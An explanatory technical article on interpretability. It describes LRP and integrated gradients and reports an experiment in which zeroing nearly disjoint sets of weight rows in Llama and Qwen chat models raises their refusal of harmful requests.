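# Redundant subspaces in language models: how different attribution methods can install the same behaviour through nearly disjoint sets of parameters

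## Background: weights, neurons and tests of what they do

A redundant subspace in a language model is a region of the model's internals where several different sets of parts can each do the same job. The idea matters when researchers try to identify which parts of a model cause a behaviour. They usually do this with an attribution method, which scores each part by its contribution to a chosen output. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues found that two such methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG), selected largely different weights in the same models, yet deleting either set made the models refuse harmful requests far more often.

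### Inside a transformer block

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of blocks with the same layout. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every block computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the refusal experiments, has 32 blocks and a residual vector of 4,096 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

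Each block makes two additions, one from an attention layer and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them like this, leaving out a rescaling step that comes before each:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting it. The stream's final value is the input token's vector plus all of these additions, so two parts of the model many layers apart can raise or lower the same output score.

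Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several parallel heads, each of which multiplies the residual stream by query (Q), key (K) and value (V) matrices. The match between the query at one position and the keys at earlier positions determines how much of each earlier position's value the head takes. An output matrix (O) then maps the mixture of values back into the residual stream.

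The MLP handles each position separately. In the original transformer it had two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put two matrices in place of the first one and multiplied their outputs together. He found that this worked better, offered no explanation, and credited "divine benevolence". Llama models use one of his variants, SwiGLU, and its three matrices go by the names gate, up and down. If x is the (rescaled) residual vector coming in, the i-th hidden value of the MLP is

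h_i = SiLU(gate_i·x) × (up_i·x)

Here gate_i and up_i are the i-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is zero at zero, stays near zero for very negative z, and approaches z when z is large. If gate_i·x is 2 and up_i·x is −3, then SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and h_i is about −5.3. The MLP then adds h_i times the i-th column of the down matrix to the residual stream, for every i. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these hidden values per block. Gerstner and Schütze point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) that the sign of h_i matters, because the same column can be added on one prompt and subtracted on another.

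### Neuron rows and neurons

Each of the seven matrices in a block (Q, K, V, O, gate, up, down) turns an input vector x into an output y = Wx + b, and each number in y comes from one row of W. Eswar and colleagues call that row a neuron row. They remove it by setting its weights and its entry in b to zero. The corresponding output is then zero at every position in every prompt, and the result is an ordinary model file that runs without further changes.

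One block of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 rows in each of Q, O and down, 1,024 in each of K and V (several query heads share one key and value head), and 14,336 in each of gate and up. That makes 43,008 rows per block and 1,376,256 in the whole model, the total Eswar and colleagues report.

In most other work, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a neuron is instead the activation h_i, a number that changes with every token. The model computes it with one gate row and one up row, and passes it on through one column of the down matrix. Each row of the down matrix combines the contributions of all 14,336 neurons to one coordinate of the residual stream, so it belongs to no single neuron. Attention rows have no counterpart among MLP neurons. "1% of rows" and "1% of neurons" are therefore different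 quantities, and a figure from a study of one does not apply directly to the other.

### Refusal, and what it means to locate it

A model trained only on raw text continues whatever it receives. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests, commonly through supervised fine-tuning (more training on example answers) or reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a request for help burning down a neighbour's house as an example of what a model should refuse. Their example of a false refusal is a model that won't explain how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a program. Researchers therefore need to measure refusal separately on harmful and harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

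Training adjusts the weights until the model refuses, without anyone designing a part of the network for refusal. The result depends on how the model was trained. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, not just the data, changed how the models computed refusal.

Locating a behaviour means identifying the components that matter for it, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat as a key step in working out a model's mechanisms. Researchers have to change a component and see what happens to the output. Watching activations is not enough, because a component can be active whenever the model refuses a request and still contribute nothing to the refusal. Zhang and Nanda got disparate results from the same models when they varied the details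 of the intervention.

### Ways of switching a part off

There are four common interventions.

- Zero ablation sets a component's activations or weights to zero.
- Mean ablation replaces its activation with the average over a reference set of prompts.
- Resampling replaces its activation with the value the component takes on some other prompt.
- Patching copies in the value from a source prompt that the researcher chose because it differs from the original in a known way.

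*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, those activations have to do with the landmark. They probably have little to do with English grammar or with the fact that the answer is a place, since both prompts share those.

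Zeroing is the crudest of the four, because later layers learned to work with a component's usual output, which may be nothing like zero. The 2024 paper *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* found that, as a result, a pared-down model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Yavuz found a case where zeroing neurons and resampling them gave opposite results. He took 12 neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the score gap between the right and the wrong option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when he gave the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the gap barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant, typically differing by 0.12 from their average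 on other questions, against a typical size of 2.53. The model relied on that steady signal, but the signal seems to have held no information about any particular city. Deleting neuron rows is a form of zero ablation, so a large effect shows that the model depended on what the rows supplied, but doesn't show what they supplied.

### Necessary, sufficient, specific

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour does not occur without it. A set of components is sufficient if it is enough to produce the behaviour. In practice both come in degrees, and Barez and colleagues define them as ratios of scores on some test of the behaviour:

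necessity = 1 − (score with the set ablated ÷ score of the intact model)

sufficiency = score with everything else ablated ÷ score of the intact model

Suppose a model scores 80% on a task, 20% with the set removed, and 60% with only the set kept. Then necessity and sufficiency are both 0.75.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two tiny circuits. If an output switches on when A *or* B is on, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing only one changes nothing. If the output needs A *and* B, both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. The "or" case is the simplest form of redundancy, and ablating one component at a time misses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about real models, where a component that the model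 uses can look dispensable because another pathway compensates when it is removed.

"Specific" has two meanings in this literature. Eswar and colleagues call an edit specific if its effect depends on which rows are chosen. They check this with a layer-matched control, a random set with the same number of rows in each layer as the selected set. If deleting the control rows does not produce the behaviour, the effect did not come merely from deleting that many rows at those depths. *MechRL* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, with a random set of connections of equal size as the comparison. Barez and colleagues, and Li and Subramani, call a set specific if it affects the target behaviour more than other behaviours.

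A set can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Li and Subramani used a method related to IG to select whole attention heads and MLP blocks for each of six tasks. On most tasks, removing the selected components did more damage than removing a matched random set, so it mattered which components were removed. But removing a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the components selected for other tasks, so the selected components were apparently important for nearly every task.

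### Sufficient edits and sufficient circuits

"Sufficient" is also ambiguous, and much of the argument over the refusal result depends on which meaning is intended. A sufficient edit is a set of components whose removal or change is enough to produce the behaviour. A sufficient circuit is a set of components that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated.

A simplified model might have just two parts. Part R adds points to the score for opening with a refusal, part C adds points to the score for opening with compliance, and the model opens with whichever scores higher. On a blatantly harmful request, R adds 5 and C adds 3, so the model refuses. On a more cleverly worded one, R adds only 2 while C still adds 3, so the model complies.

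If we delete C, the clever request gets 2 points for refusal and 0 for compliance, so the model refuses it. This makes C a sufficient edit for refusal. But C is not a sufficient circuit for refusal, because the model never refuses anything if we keep C and delete R. The sufficient circuit is R, which still produces the refusal of the blatant request when C is gone. Deleting R doesn't install refusal anywhere, so the edit and the circuit have no parts in common in this toy model. It would be a mistake to call C "the refusal mechanism" because editing it produced refusal, since C is the one part that works against refusal.

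Tests for sufficient circuits differ from tests for edits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency as the model's accuracy when connections inside the circuit carry their normal values and all other connections carry values from an altered prompt. The result depends on exactly what the researchers replace. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Its test keeps 67 attention heads and the late MLPs, and replaces the output of every other head only at the position where the model gives its answer, so earlier positions run normally. The test therefore shows that the 67 heads can read out what the model has already computed from the examples, but not how the model computed it. The paper also reports that the result depends heavily on the choice of replacement value.

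The refusal study tests edits. Eswar and colleagues claim that their sets of rows are sufficient and specific, and state that they do not claim the sets are necessary or unique.

### Perplexity

An edit that wrecks a model can change its behaviour in any number of uninteresting ways, so researchers also check whether the model can still handle ordinary text. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens, take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms, and undo the logarithm:

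perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave equal probability to 16 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 16. Shazeer's gated layers lowered a model's perplexity from about 5.3 to about 5.1 on a fill-in-the-gap task, and gains of that size can persuade people to change an architecture. Damaging a model can raise perplexity far more. On a set of Wikipedia text, Eswar and colleagues measured 16.5 for the intact Llama-3.2-1B, 993 after zeroing a random 5% of its rows, and about 15,000 after zeroing a different random 5%. Perplexity tracks only fluency, so a model can keep a good score while losing some of its ability to reason.

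Suppose someone deletes a small set of rows and the model starts refusing harmful requests. The model still answers harmless requests, its perplexity hardly changes, and deleting random rows at the same depths does not have the same effect. A colleague using a different attribution method then deletes another set from the original model, with almost no rows in common, and it passes all the same tests. It is unclear what the two of them have found.

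## How two attribution methods score the same network differently

Two attribution methods can rank the parts of one network in opposite orders even when both work as designed. LRP and IG each take a number the model computes, such as the logit of one token, and divide it among the parts that led to it. They use different rules to divide it, so they can disagree even on a function with only three inputs.

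### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. LRP sets the output's relevance to its value, then works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2.

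For a linear layer, which computes z_j = Σ_i w_ji·x_i + b_j, this is the epsilon rule:

R_i = Σ_j [ w_ji·x_i / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) ] × R_j

The small constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when z_j is close to zero. Relevance can be negative, which marks a part that worked against the output. An activation function such as SiLU has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through it.

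Without biases, and with a negligible ε, the relevance in every layer sums to the model's output, which is called the conservation property. A bias breaks conservation because the inputs of unit j then receive a total of R_j × (1 − b_j/z_j) instead of R_j. When z_j is positive, a positive bias absorbs some of the relevance, and a negative bias leaves the inputs with more than the unit had. Bach and colleagues also concede that conservation doesn't determine a single explanation. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules satisfy, including some that give explanations that make little sense.

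Transformers need extra rules because they multiply computed quantities together. The refusal study uses the rules from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which split a product's relevance equally between the two numbers multiplied. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by the values, so half of the relevance goes to each. The weights' half then passes back through the softmax, which turns query-key match scores into weights that sum to 1, and is split equally between the queries and keys.

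The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, arguing that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias. *Revisiting LRP* finds that relevance is also lost because existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the model's encoding of token positions, which carries some of it. AttnLRP treats the divisor in the rescaling step before each layer as a constant and passes relevance through that step unchanged.

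These choices affect which rows a researcher can find. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so query and key rows always score zero, whereas AttnLRP can give them nonzero scores. In the gated MLPs of Llama models, the equal split applies to each product of a gate and an up value, so the outputs of gate row i and up row i always receive the same relevance.

LRP was built to score inputs, but it also computes relevance for everything between the output and the inputs. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the LXT software library that Eswar and colleagues used, describes the values for individual neurons as a by-product. The relevance that reaches a row's output can therefore serve as the row's score.

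### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a function f with respect to an input is the rate at which f changes when that input changes slightly. It fails as an importance score where the function has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole rise.

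Their remedy was to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the example above, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so IG = 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

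Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough for most networks, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and using more points if they don't. Eswar and colleagues used 16, slightly below that range, presumably because each point requires another backward pass through the model.

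Researchers score an internal component by averaging the gradient with respect to its value and multiplying that average by the change in the value between baseline and input.

IG also requires a choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all the token vectors to zero, which does not correspond to any possible text. Eswar and colleagues also start from zero, but in *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) start from a second prompt with a different answer, so "IG" refers to rather different scores in the two papers. Arras and colleagues left IG out of their comparison partly because ordinary use provides no known right answer for tuning the baseline or the number of steps.

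### Three inputs, two rankings

Take the function

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.7·x3

at x1 = x2 = x3 = 1. The first term is 1 and the second is 0.7, so f = 1.7.

IG with a baseline of zero raises all three inputs together from 0 to 1. Until they reach 0.5, x1 + x2 is below 1 and the ReLU outputs zero, so x1 and x2 have no effect. After that, each has a gradient of 1. Averaging the gradients over the path gives x1 and x2 scores of 0.5 each. The gradient for x3 is 0.7 throughout, so x3 scores 0.7 and ranks first. The scores sum to 1.7, as completeness requires.

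LRP starts with a relevance of 1.7 at the output. The ReLU term receives 1 and x3 receives 0.7, the amounts they contributed to the output. The 1 passes unchanged through the ReLU to the sum x1 + x2 − 1, which equals 1. Since x1 and x2 each contributed 1 to this total of 1, the epsilon rule (with ε near zero) gives each of them the full 1, and the bias receives the remaining −1. Of the three inputs, x3 now ranks last, with a score of 0.7.

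| Input | IG score | LRP score | f after zeroing this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| x3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Suppose the network shows a behaviour whenever f is above 1.2, and two researchers each zero a single input to stop it. The researcher using IG zeroes x3, which lowers f to 1.0. The researcher using LRP zeroes x1 (or x2, which ties with it), which lowers f to 0.7. Both stop the behaviour, using different inputs. If the cutoff were 0.9, only the LRP choice would work, but a pass/fail test at 1.2 doesn't show this difference.

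LRP and IG each match the effect of a different ablation, so these tests do not show that LRP is right here. Zeroing x1 alone lowers f by 1, which equals the LRP score for x1. Zeroing x1 and x2 together also lowers f by only 1, which equals the sum of their IG scores (0.5 + 0.5) and not of their LRP scores (1 + 1). LRP's match for x1 also depends on the ReLU's threshold. If the threshold were 1.5 instead of 1, LRP would still give x1 and x2 a score of 1 each and IG would give them 0.25 each, but zeroing either one would lower f by 0.5.

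IG's scores depend on the baseline and the number of steps. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), x1 scores 0, x2 scores 1 and x3 scores 0.7, because x1 no longer changes along the path. Sixteen steps happen to give exactly 0.5 for x1, but five give 0.6, and the scores then add up to 1.9 instead of 1.7, the kind of error the completeness check catches.

LRP also depends on the order in which a network does its arithmetic. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the equal-split rule gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule gives 12, 6 and 6. IG depends only on the function, so from a zero baseline it gives 8 to each number in either order.

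The same thing happens in a gated MLP. In the earlier example, the gate output is 2, the up output is −3, and the hidden value h_i is about −5.3. AttnLRP gives each output −2.6, while IG, starting with both at zero, gives −2.9 to the gate output and −2.3 to the up output.

LRP and IG can disagree because of thresholds, saturation, biases or baselines, even when neither is faulty. Sometimes no fact determines which score is right. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG gives all the credit to x1 while another respectable method splits it evenly, and they call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Some simpler scores, however, do much worse.

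### Scores that ignore the output

Eswar and colleagues compared LRP and IG with three cheaper ways of ranking rows:

- Magnitude is the average absolute weight in the row, and needs no data.
- Wanda, a criterion borrowed from work on shrinking models, multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size (root mean square) of the input it acts on, and adds up the results.
- Mean activation is the average absolute value of the row's output over a set of sample texts.

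None of these scores uses the model's final output. A row therefore gets the same score whether the researcher is studying refusal or grammar, and the score doesn't show whether the row raises or lowers the logit in question. Magnitude and Wanda can also give a high score to a row that does nothing. Take a row with weights 3 and −3 whose two inputs always equal 2. Its magnitude is 3 and its Wanda score is 12, but its output is always 0. Mean activation correctly gives this row a score of 0, but it would give a high score to a row with a large output that later layers cancel.

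### Tests on language models

An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores match the effects of changing the parts it scored. Most tests of this have used input tokens, and LRP has done better than IG in them. Achtibat and colleagues tested their own method, AttnLRP, by removing tokens from the input of Llama 2-7B, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.9, IG 4.1 and random attributions about zero.

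You and colleagues instead compared scores with leave-one-out, the change in output when a single token is removed. They used BERT, a small, old language model, on short film reviews. The correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for IG. But when they also ran a removal test much like the one above, AttnLRP came first, slightly ahead of leave-one-out itself. The ranking of methods evidently depends on which test of faithfulness is used.

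The refusal study needs scores for weight rows, and a method that scores tokens well may not score rows well. Before turning to refusal, Eswar and colleagues tested each method on five models by zeroing the 30% of rows it ranked least important for predicting ordinary text. Perplexity should rise less when the ranking is better.

| Model | LRP | IG | Best of magnitude, Wanda, mean activation and random |
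|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 288 | 603 | 93,828 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 599 | 993 | 48,289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 830 | 98 | 139,874 |
| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 229 | about 66,000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 514 | 135 | 316,743 |

*Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows, from Eswar and colleagues.*

Both attribution methods are far better than the alternatives at finding rows the model doesn't need, with LRP ahead on the two smallest models and IG on the other three. But neither is good enough to remove 30% of a model safely. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67% on eight standard tasks when intact, 38% after the IG cut, and 29% after the LRP cut, which is no better than its 32% after random rows were removed. The reverse test, zeroing the highest-ranked 30%, is less informative because it severely damaged the 8B model under every method, and magnitude did more damage than IG.

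Eswar and colleagues also checked whether the rankings were reproducible by comparing those from 8 sample texts with those from 128. Wanda's were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.9998) and LRP's were the least stable (0.913). But Wanda was hundreds of times worse than LRP on perplexity, so getting the same rows on every run is little evidence that they are the right ones.

There may also be a limit to what fixed rules can achieve. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which proves that any attribution method with both completeness and linearity, such as IG, can fail to do better than guessing at how a model would respond to changes in its input. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, but Arora and colleagues did get better results by training the scores directly. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how much of a model's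 preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked components keep their normal values, their method scored 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

On the same benchmark, AttnLRP and a variant of IG that samples random points along the path both produced rankings close to those of the trained method. Weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads almost the same way as the trained method but ranked MLP blocks differently. However, these rankings cover only whole heads and blocks. A single MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B contains 32,768 rows, so two methods can agree on every block and still pick different rows inside it.

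## The refusal experiment: two sets of rows, one behaviour

Eswar and colleagues tested whether choosing rows with different attribution methods leads to different refusal behaviour. They scored each row of four chat models by its effect on refusal, once with LRP and once with IG, then zeroed the top-ranked rows and counted refusals. The two methods' top-ranked rows hardly overlapped, but the edits had similar effects on Llama-3.1-8B. It refused 49% of a set of hate-speech requests before any edit, 82% after the LRP edit and 84% after the IG edit.

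### The prompts

The experiment needs pairs of prompts, one risky and one ordinary, that are otherwise alike. Eswar and colleagues took theirs from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which introduced CAST, a way of making a model refuse chosen kinds of request. The CAST team had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,300 ordinary instructions five times, keeping the sentence structure but adding sexual content, a legal question, hate speech, crime planning or a health question. For example, a request for three adjectives that describe a day became requests for three synonyms for intimate relations, three aspects of copyright law, three derogatory terms for others, three actions for a heist, and three factors that affect digestion.

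Eswar and colleagues call their five categories (adult, legal, hate, crime and medical) harm domains, but the legal and medical ones include harmless topics such as copyright law and digestion. Xie, Qi and colleagues tested more than 50 models on *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of potentially unsafe requests, and found that most answer requests for legal advice. The intact Llama-3.1-8B refuses only 2.4% of the legal prompts, which is mostly good behaviour, and an edit that raises this figure teaches the model to refuse reasonable questions. More refusal is clearly an improvement only in the hate and crime domains.

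The ordinary prompts are also simple, everyday requests, such as listing adjectives. Only a badly broken model would refuse them, so a low refusal rate is an easy test to pass.

### From a refusal margin to a list of rows

For each domain, Eswar and colleagues used 64 pairs of prompts to choose the rows. They first computed a refusal margin, which is the score of refusal-opening tokens minus the score of compliance-opening tokens at the end of the prompt. These are the first tokens of phrases from two fixed lists of up to 40 phrases, one for refusal (such as "Unfortunately" and "I must decline") and one for compliance (such as "Sure" and "Absolutely").

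The paper defines the margin in two ways. The main text takes the highest logit in each list:

m(x) = max (refusal logits) − max (compliance logits)

The step-by-step algorithm takes the average of each list:

m(x) = mean (refusal logits) − mean (compliance logits)

The margin between refusal and compliance logits can have opposite signs depending on whether it is computed from the maximum or the mean of each token list. If two refusal tokens have logits of 10 and 2, and two compliance tokens both have 7, the margin is 3 using the maximum and −1 using the mean. The two definitions also give the attribution method different starting points, since the maximum involves one token from each list and the mean involves all of them. Someone repeating the experiment with the other definition might well get different rows.

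LRP or IG then gives every row i a signed score R_i(x) for its contribution to the margin on prompt x. A positive score means that the row pushed towards refusal, and a negative score means that it pushed towards compliance. The next step discards the positive scores and averages what remains over the risky prompts and, separately, over the ordinary ones:

I_i = average of max(−R_i(x), 0)

The result measures how strongly row i promotes compliance. Within each layer, the algorithm converts these values to percentile ranks between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the rank on ordinary prompts from the rank on risky prompts to get the contrastive compliance score:

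C_i = rank of I_i on risky prompts − rank of I_i on ordinary prompts

The subtraction removes rows that promote compliance with any request at all. A last term protects rows that the model needs for language in general. It uses each row's importance for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, again as a percentile rank within the layer, with a weight λ:

S_i = C_i − λ × rank of language importance

The edit zeroes the fraction k of rows with the highest S. Here are three invented rows, with λ = 0.5:

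| Row | Rank on risky prompts | Rank on ordinary prompts | C | Language rank | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

Row 2 promotes compliance most strongly on risky prompts, but it is not selected because it also promotes compliance on ordinary prompts. Row 3 has the best contrast between the two, but it ranks below row 1 because it is also important for ordinary text. When Eswar and colleagues used LRP to zero 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows for the hate domain, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised refusal from 70% to 81%. With no penalty, the edit zeroed rows that are important for language in general, and the model lost fluency.

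Percentile ranks also discard magnitude, so the top row in a layer that barely affects the margin gets the same rank as the top row in a layer that affects it a lot.

Every step here searches for rows that promote compliance. Zeroing these rows therefore resembles deleting part C of the two-part toy model, which removed the opposition to refusal and left the source of refusal intact. A zeroed row need not help produce refusals.

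*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) selects parameters in a similar way. Its method scores individual weights instead of rows and selects those whose removal would make a harmful response less likely. It then excludes any that also matter for general tasks, whereas Eswar and colleagues only lower the scores of such rows.

### The design

The four models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues tested LRP, IG and random selection on each model in all five domains, for 60 edits. They also tested mean activation and a "consensus" selector, which averages each row's LRP and IG ranks, but only on Llama-3.1-8B. This made 70 combinations of model, selector and domain in total, which they call cells.

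For each LRP or IG cell, Eswar and colleagues tried six values of λ and six of k, and sometimes a few more. They kept the pair that gave the most refusals on risky prompts, as long as the model refused at most 10% of ordinary prompts and its perplexity stayed at or below 100. By the paper's definitions, the refusal rates on risky prompts come from the 500 risky test prompts. The headline figures are therefore the best of 36 or more attempts, chosen on the same prompts used to report them, and would probably be somewhat lower on a fresh set. Eswar and colleagues argue that the results aren't flukes of one setting, because neighbouring settings came within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best.

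A perplexity limit of 100 is loose. The intact Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 25, and its LRP edit for the medical domain, which removed 15% of the rows, still passed with a perplexity of 99.

They also measured each edit's side effects. They used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of about 1,000 safe prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024) that several leading models had wrongly refused, and tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

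### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

| Domain | Method | Rows zeroed | Risky prompts refused | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | Perplexity | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | LRP | 2% | 0.824 | 0.78 | 13 | −0.22 |
| Hate | IG | 0.5% | 0.844 | 0.81 | 13 | −0.27 |
| Crime | LRP | 2% | 0.908 | 0.88 | 13 | −0.32 |
| Crime | IG | 0.5% | 0.838 | 0.66 | 13 | −0.34 |
| Adult | LRP | 1% | 0.486 | 0.68 | 13 | −0.28 |
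| Adult | IG | 0.5% | 0.544 | 0.57 | 13 | −0.45 |
| Medical | LRP | 10% | 0.742 | 0.62 | 40 | −0.51 |
| Medical | IG | 1% | 0.576 | 0.64 | 13 | −0.33 |
| Legal | LRP | 10% | 0.480 | 0.68 | 50 | −0.51 |
| Legal | IG | 1% | 0.540 | 0.64 | 13 | −0.45 |

*LRP and IG edits of Llama-3.1-8B at their chosen settings, from Eswar and colleagues. The intact model refused 0.488 of hate prompts, 0.024 of legal prompts and about 0.30 of OR-Bench-Hard, and solved 0.51 of GSM8K.*

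In the hate domain, the difference between the refusal rates of 0.824 and 0.844 is within sampling error. The two edited models need not refuse exactly the same prompts, but rates this high mean that their refusals overlap on at least 67% of the prompts. On ordinary prompts, the models' refusal rates were 0.4% and 1.6%. The IG edit for the adult domain was the only edit in the grid that could not meet the 10% limit, so Eswar and colleagues relaxed it to 20% to get a result.

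IG needed far fewer rows than LRP. Its hate edit zeroed about 6,900 rows, compared with about 27,500 for LRP's. The consensus selector picked another set and did as well as either method on these two domains, scoring 0.846 on hate and 0.948 on crime.

To compare the selections at equal size, Eswar and colleagues took the top 1% of rows from each method and computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 3% and 6% in all 20 combinations of model and domain. That is about ten times the overlap between LRP and a random selection, so the methods agree more often than chance, though how informative this comparison is depends on details of the measure. The hate edits that produced the refusal rates zeroed 2% and 0.5% of rows, so the overlap was not measured on the same sets.

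Changing the attribution method altered which rows were selected much more than changing the type of harm did. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows for hate and for crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, while LRP's and IG's top rows for hate had an overlap of 0.049. The medical and legal rows had an overlap of 0.287, and neither set overlapped with the hate or crime rows by more than 0.13. Eswar and colleagues take this grouping as a sign that the model organises refusal by type of harm. It could also come partly from the prompts, because only the medical and legal domains contain many harmless questions.

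Refusal is only mildly concentrated in the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B. Gate and up rows make up 77.6% of LRP's top 1% of rows, but they also make up two thirds of all rows in the model. The paper bases its description of refusal as concentrated in the MLPs on the 77.6% figure.

### Do the particular rows matter?

An edit might work merely because it removes many rows in the right layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues built three layer-matched controls per domain for the LRP edits of Llama-3.1-8B, picking the rows in each layer at random.

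| Domain | Real LRP edit | Average control | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Adult | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

*Share of risky prompts refused, from Eswar and colleagues, who rescored the real edits alongside the controls. The legal edit's rate moved from 0.480 to 0.560 in the process.*

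For hate, LRP's rows raised refusal from 0.488 to 0.814, while random rows at the same depths lowered it to 0.274. This result is convincing because best-of-36 tuning could not plausibly explain a gap that wide.

The medical gap is the largest in the table but probably the weakest evidence. Its controls were models with a random 10% of their rows set to zero. When Eswar and colleagues did that to the base version of the same model, with rows drawn from all layers, perplexity rose from 10.6 to about 40,000. A model in that state produces gibberish, which doesn't count as a refusal. They don't report perplexity for the controls, so the 0.003 may only show that the control models could no longer write a sentence.

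The hate and crime controls zeroed 2%, which does less harm (a plain random 2% gave a perplexity of 32). The real edit still had an advantage unrelated to refusal, because its language penalty steered it away from rows that matter for language and the controls had no such penalty. A stricter control would zero random rows that matter as little for language as the edited ones.

The mean-activation edits partly fill this gap. They used the language penalty and kept perplexity at 13, but cut refusal on hate from 0.488 to 0.124. Removing thousands of rows while keeping the model fluent is therefore not enough to install refusal, which also depends on which rows are removed.

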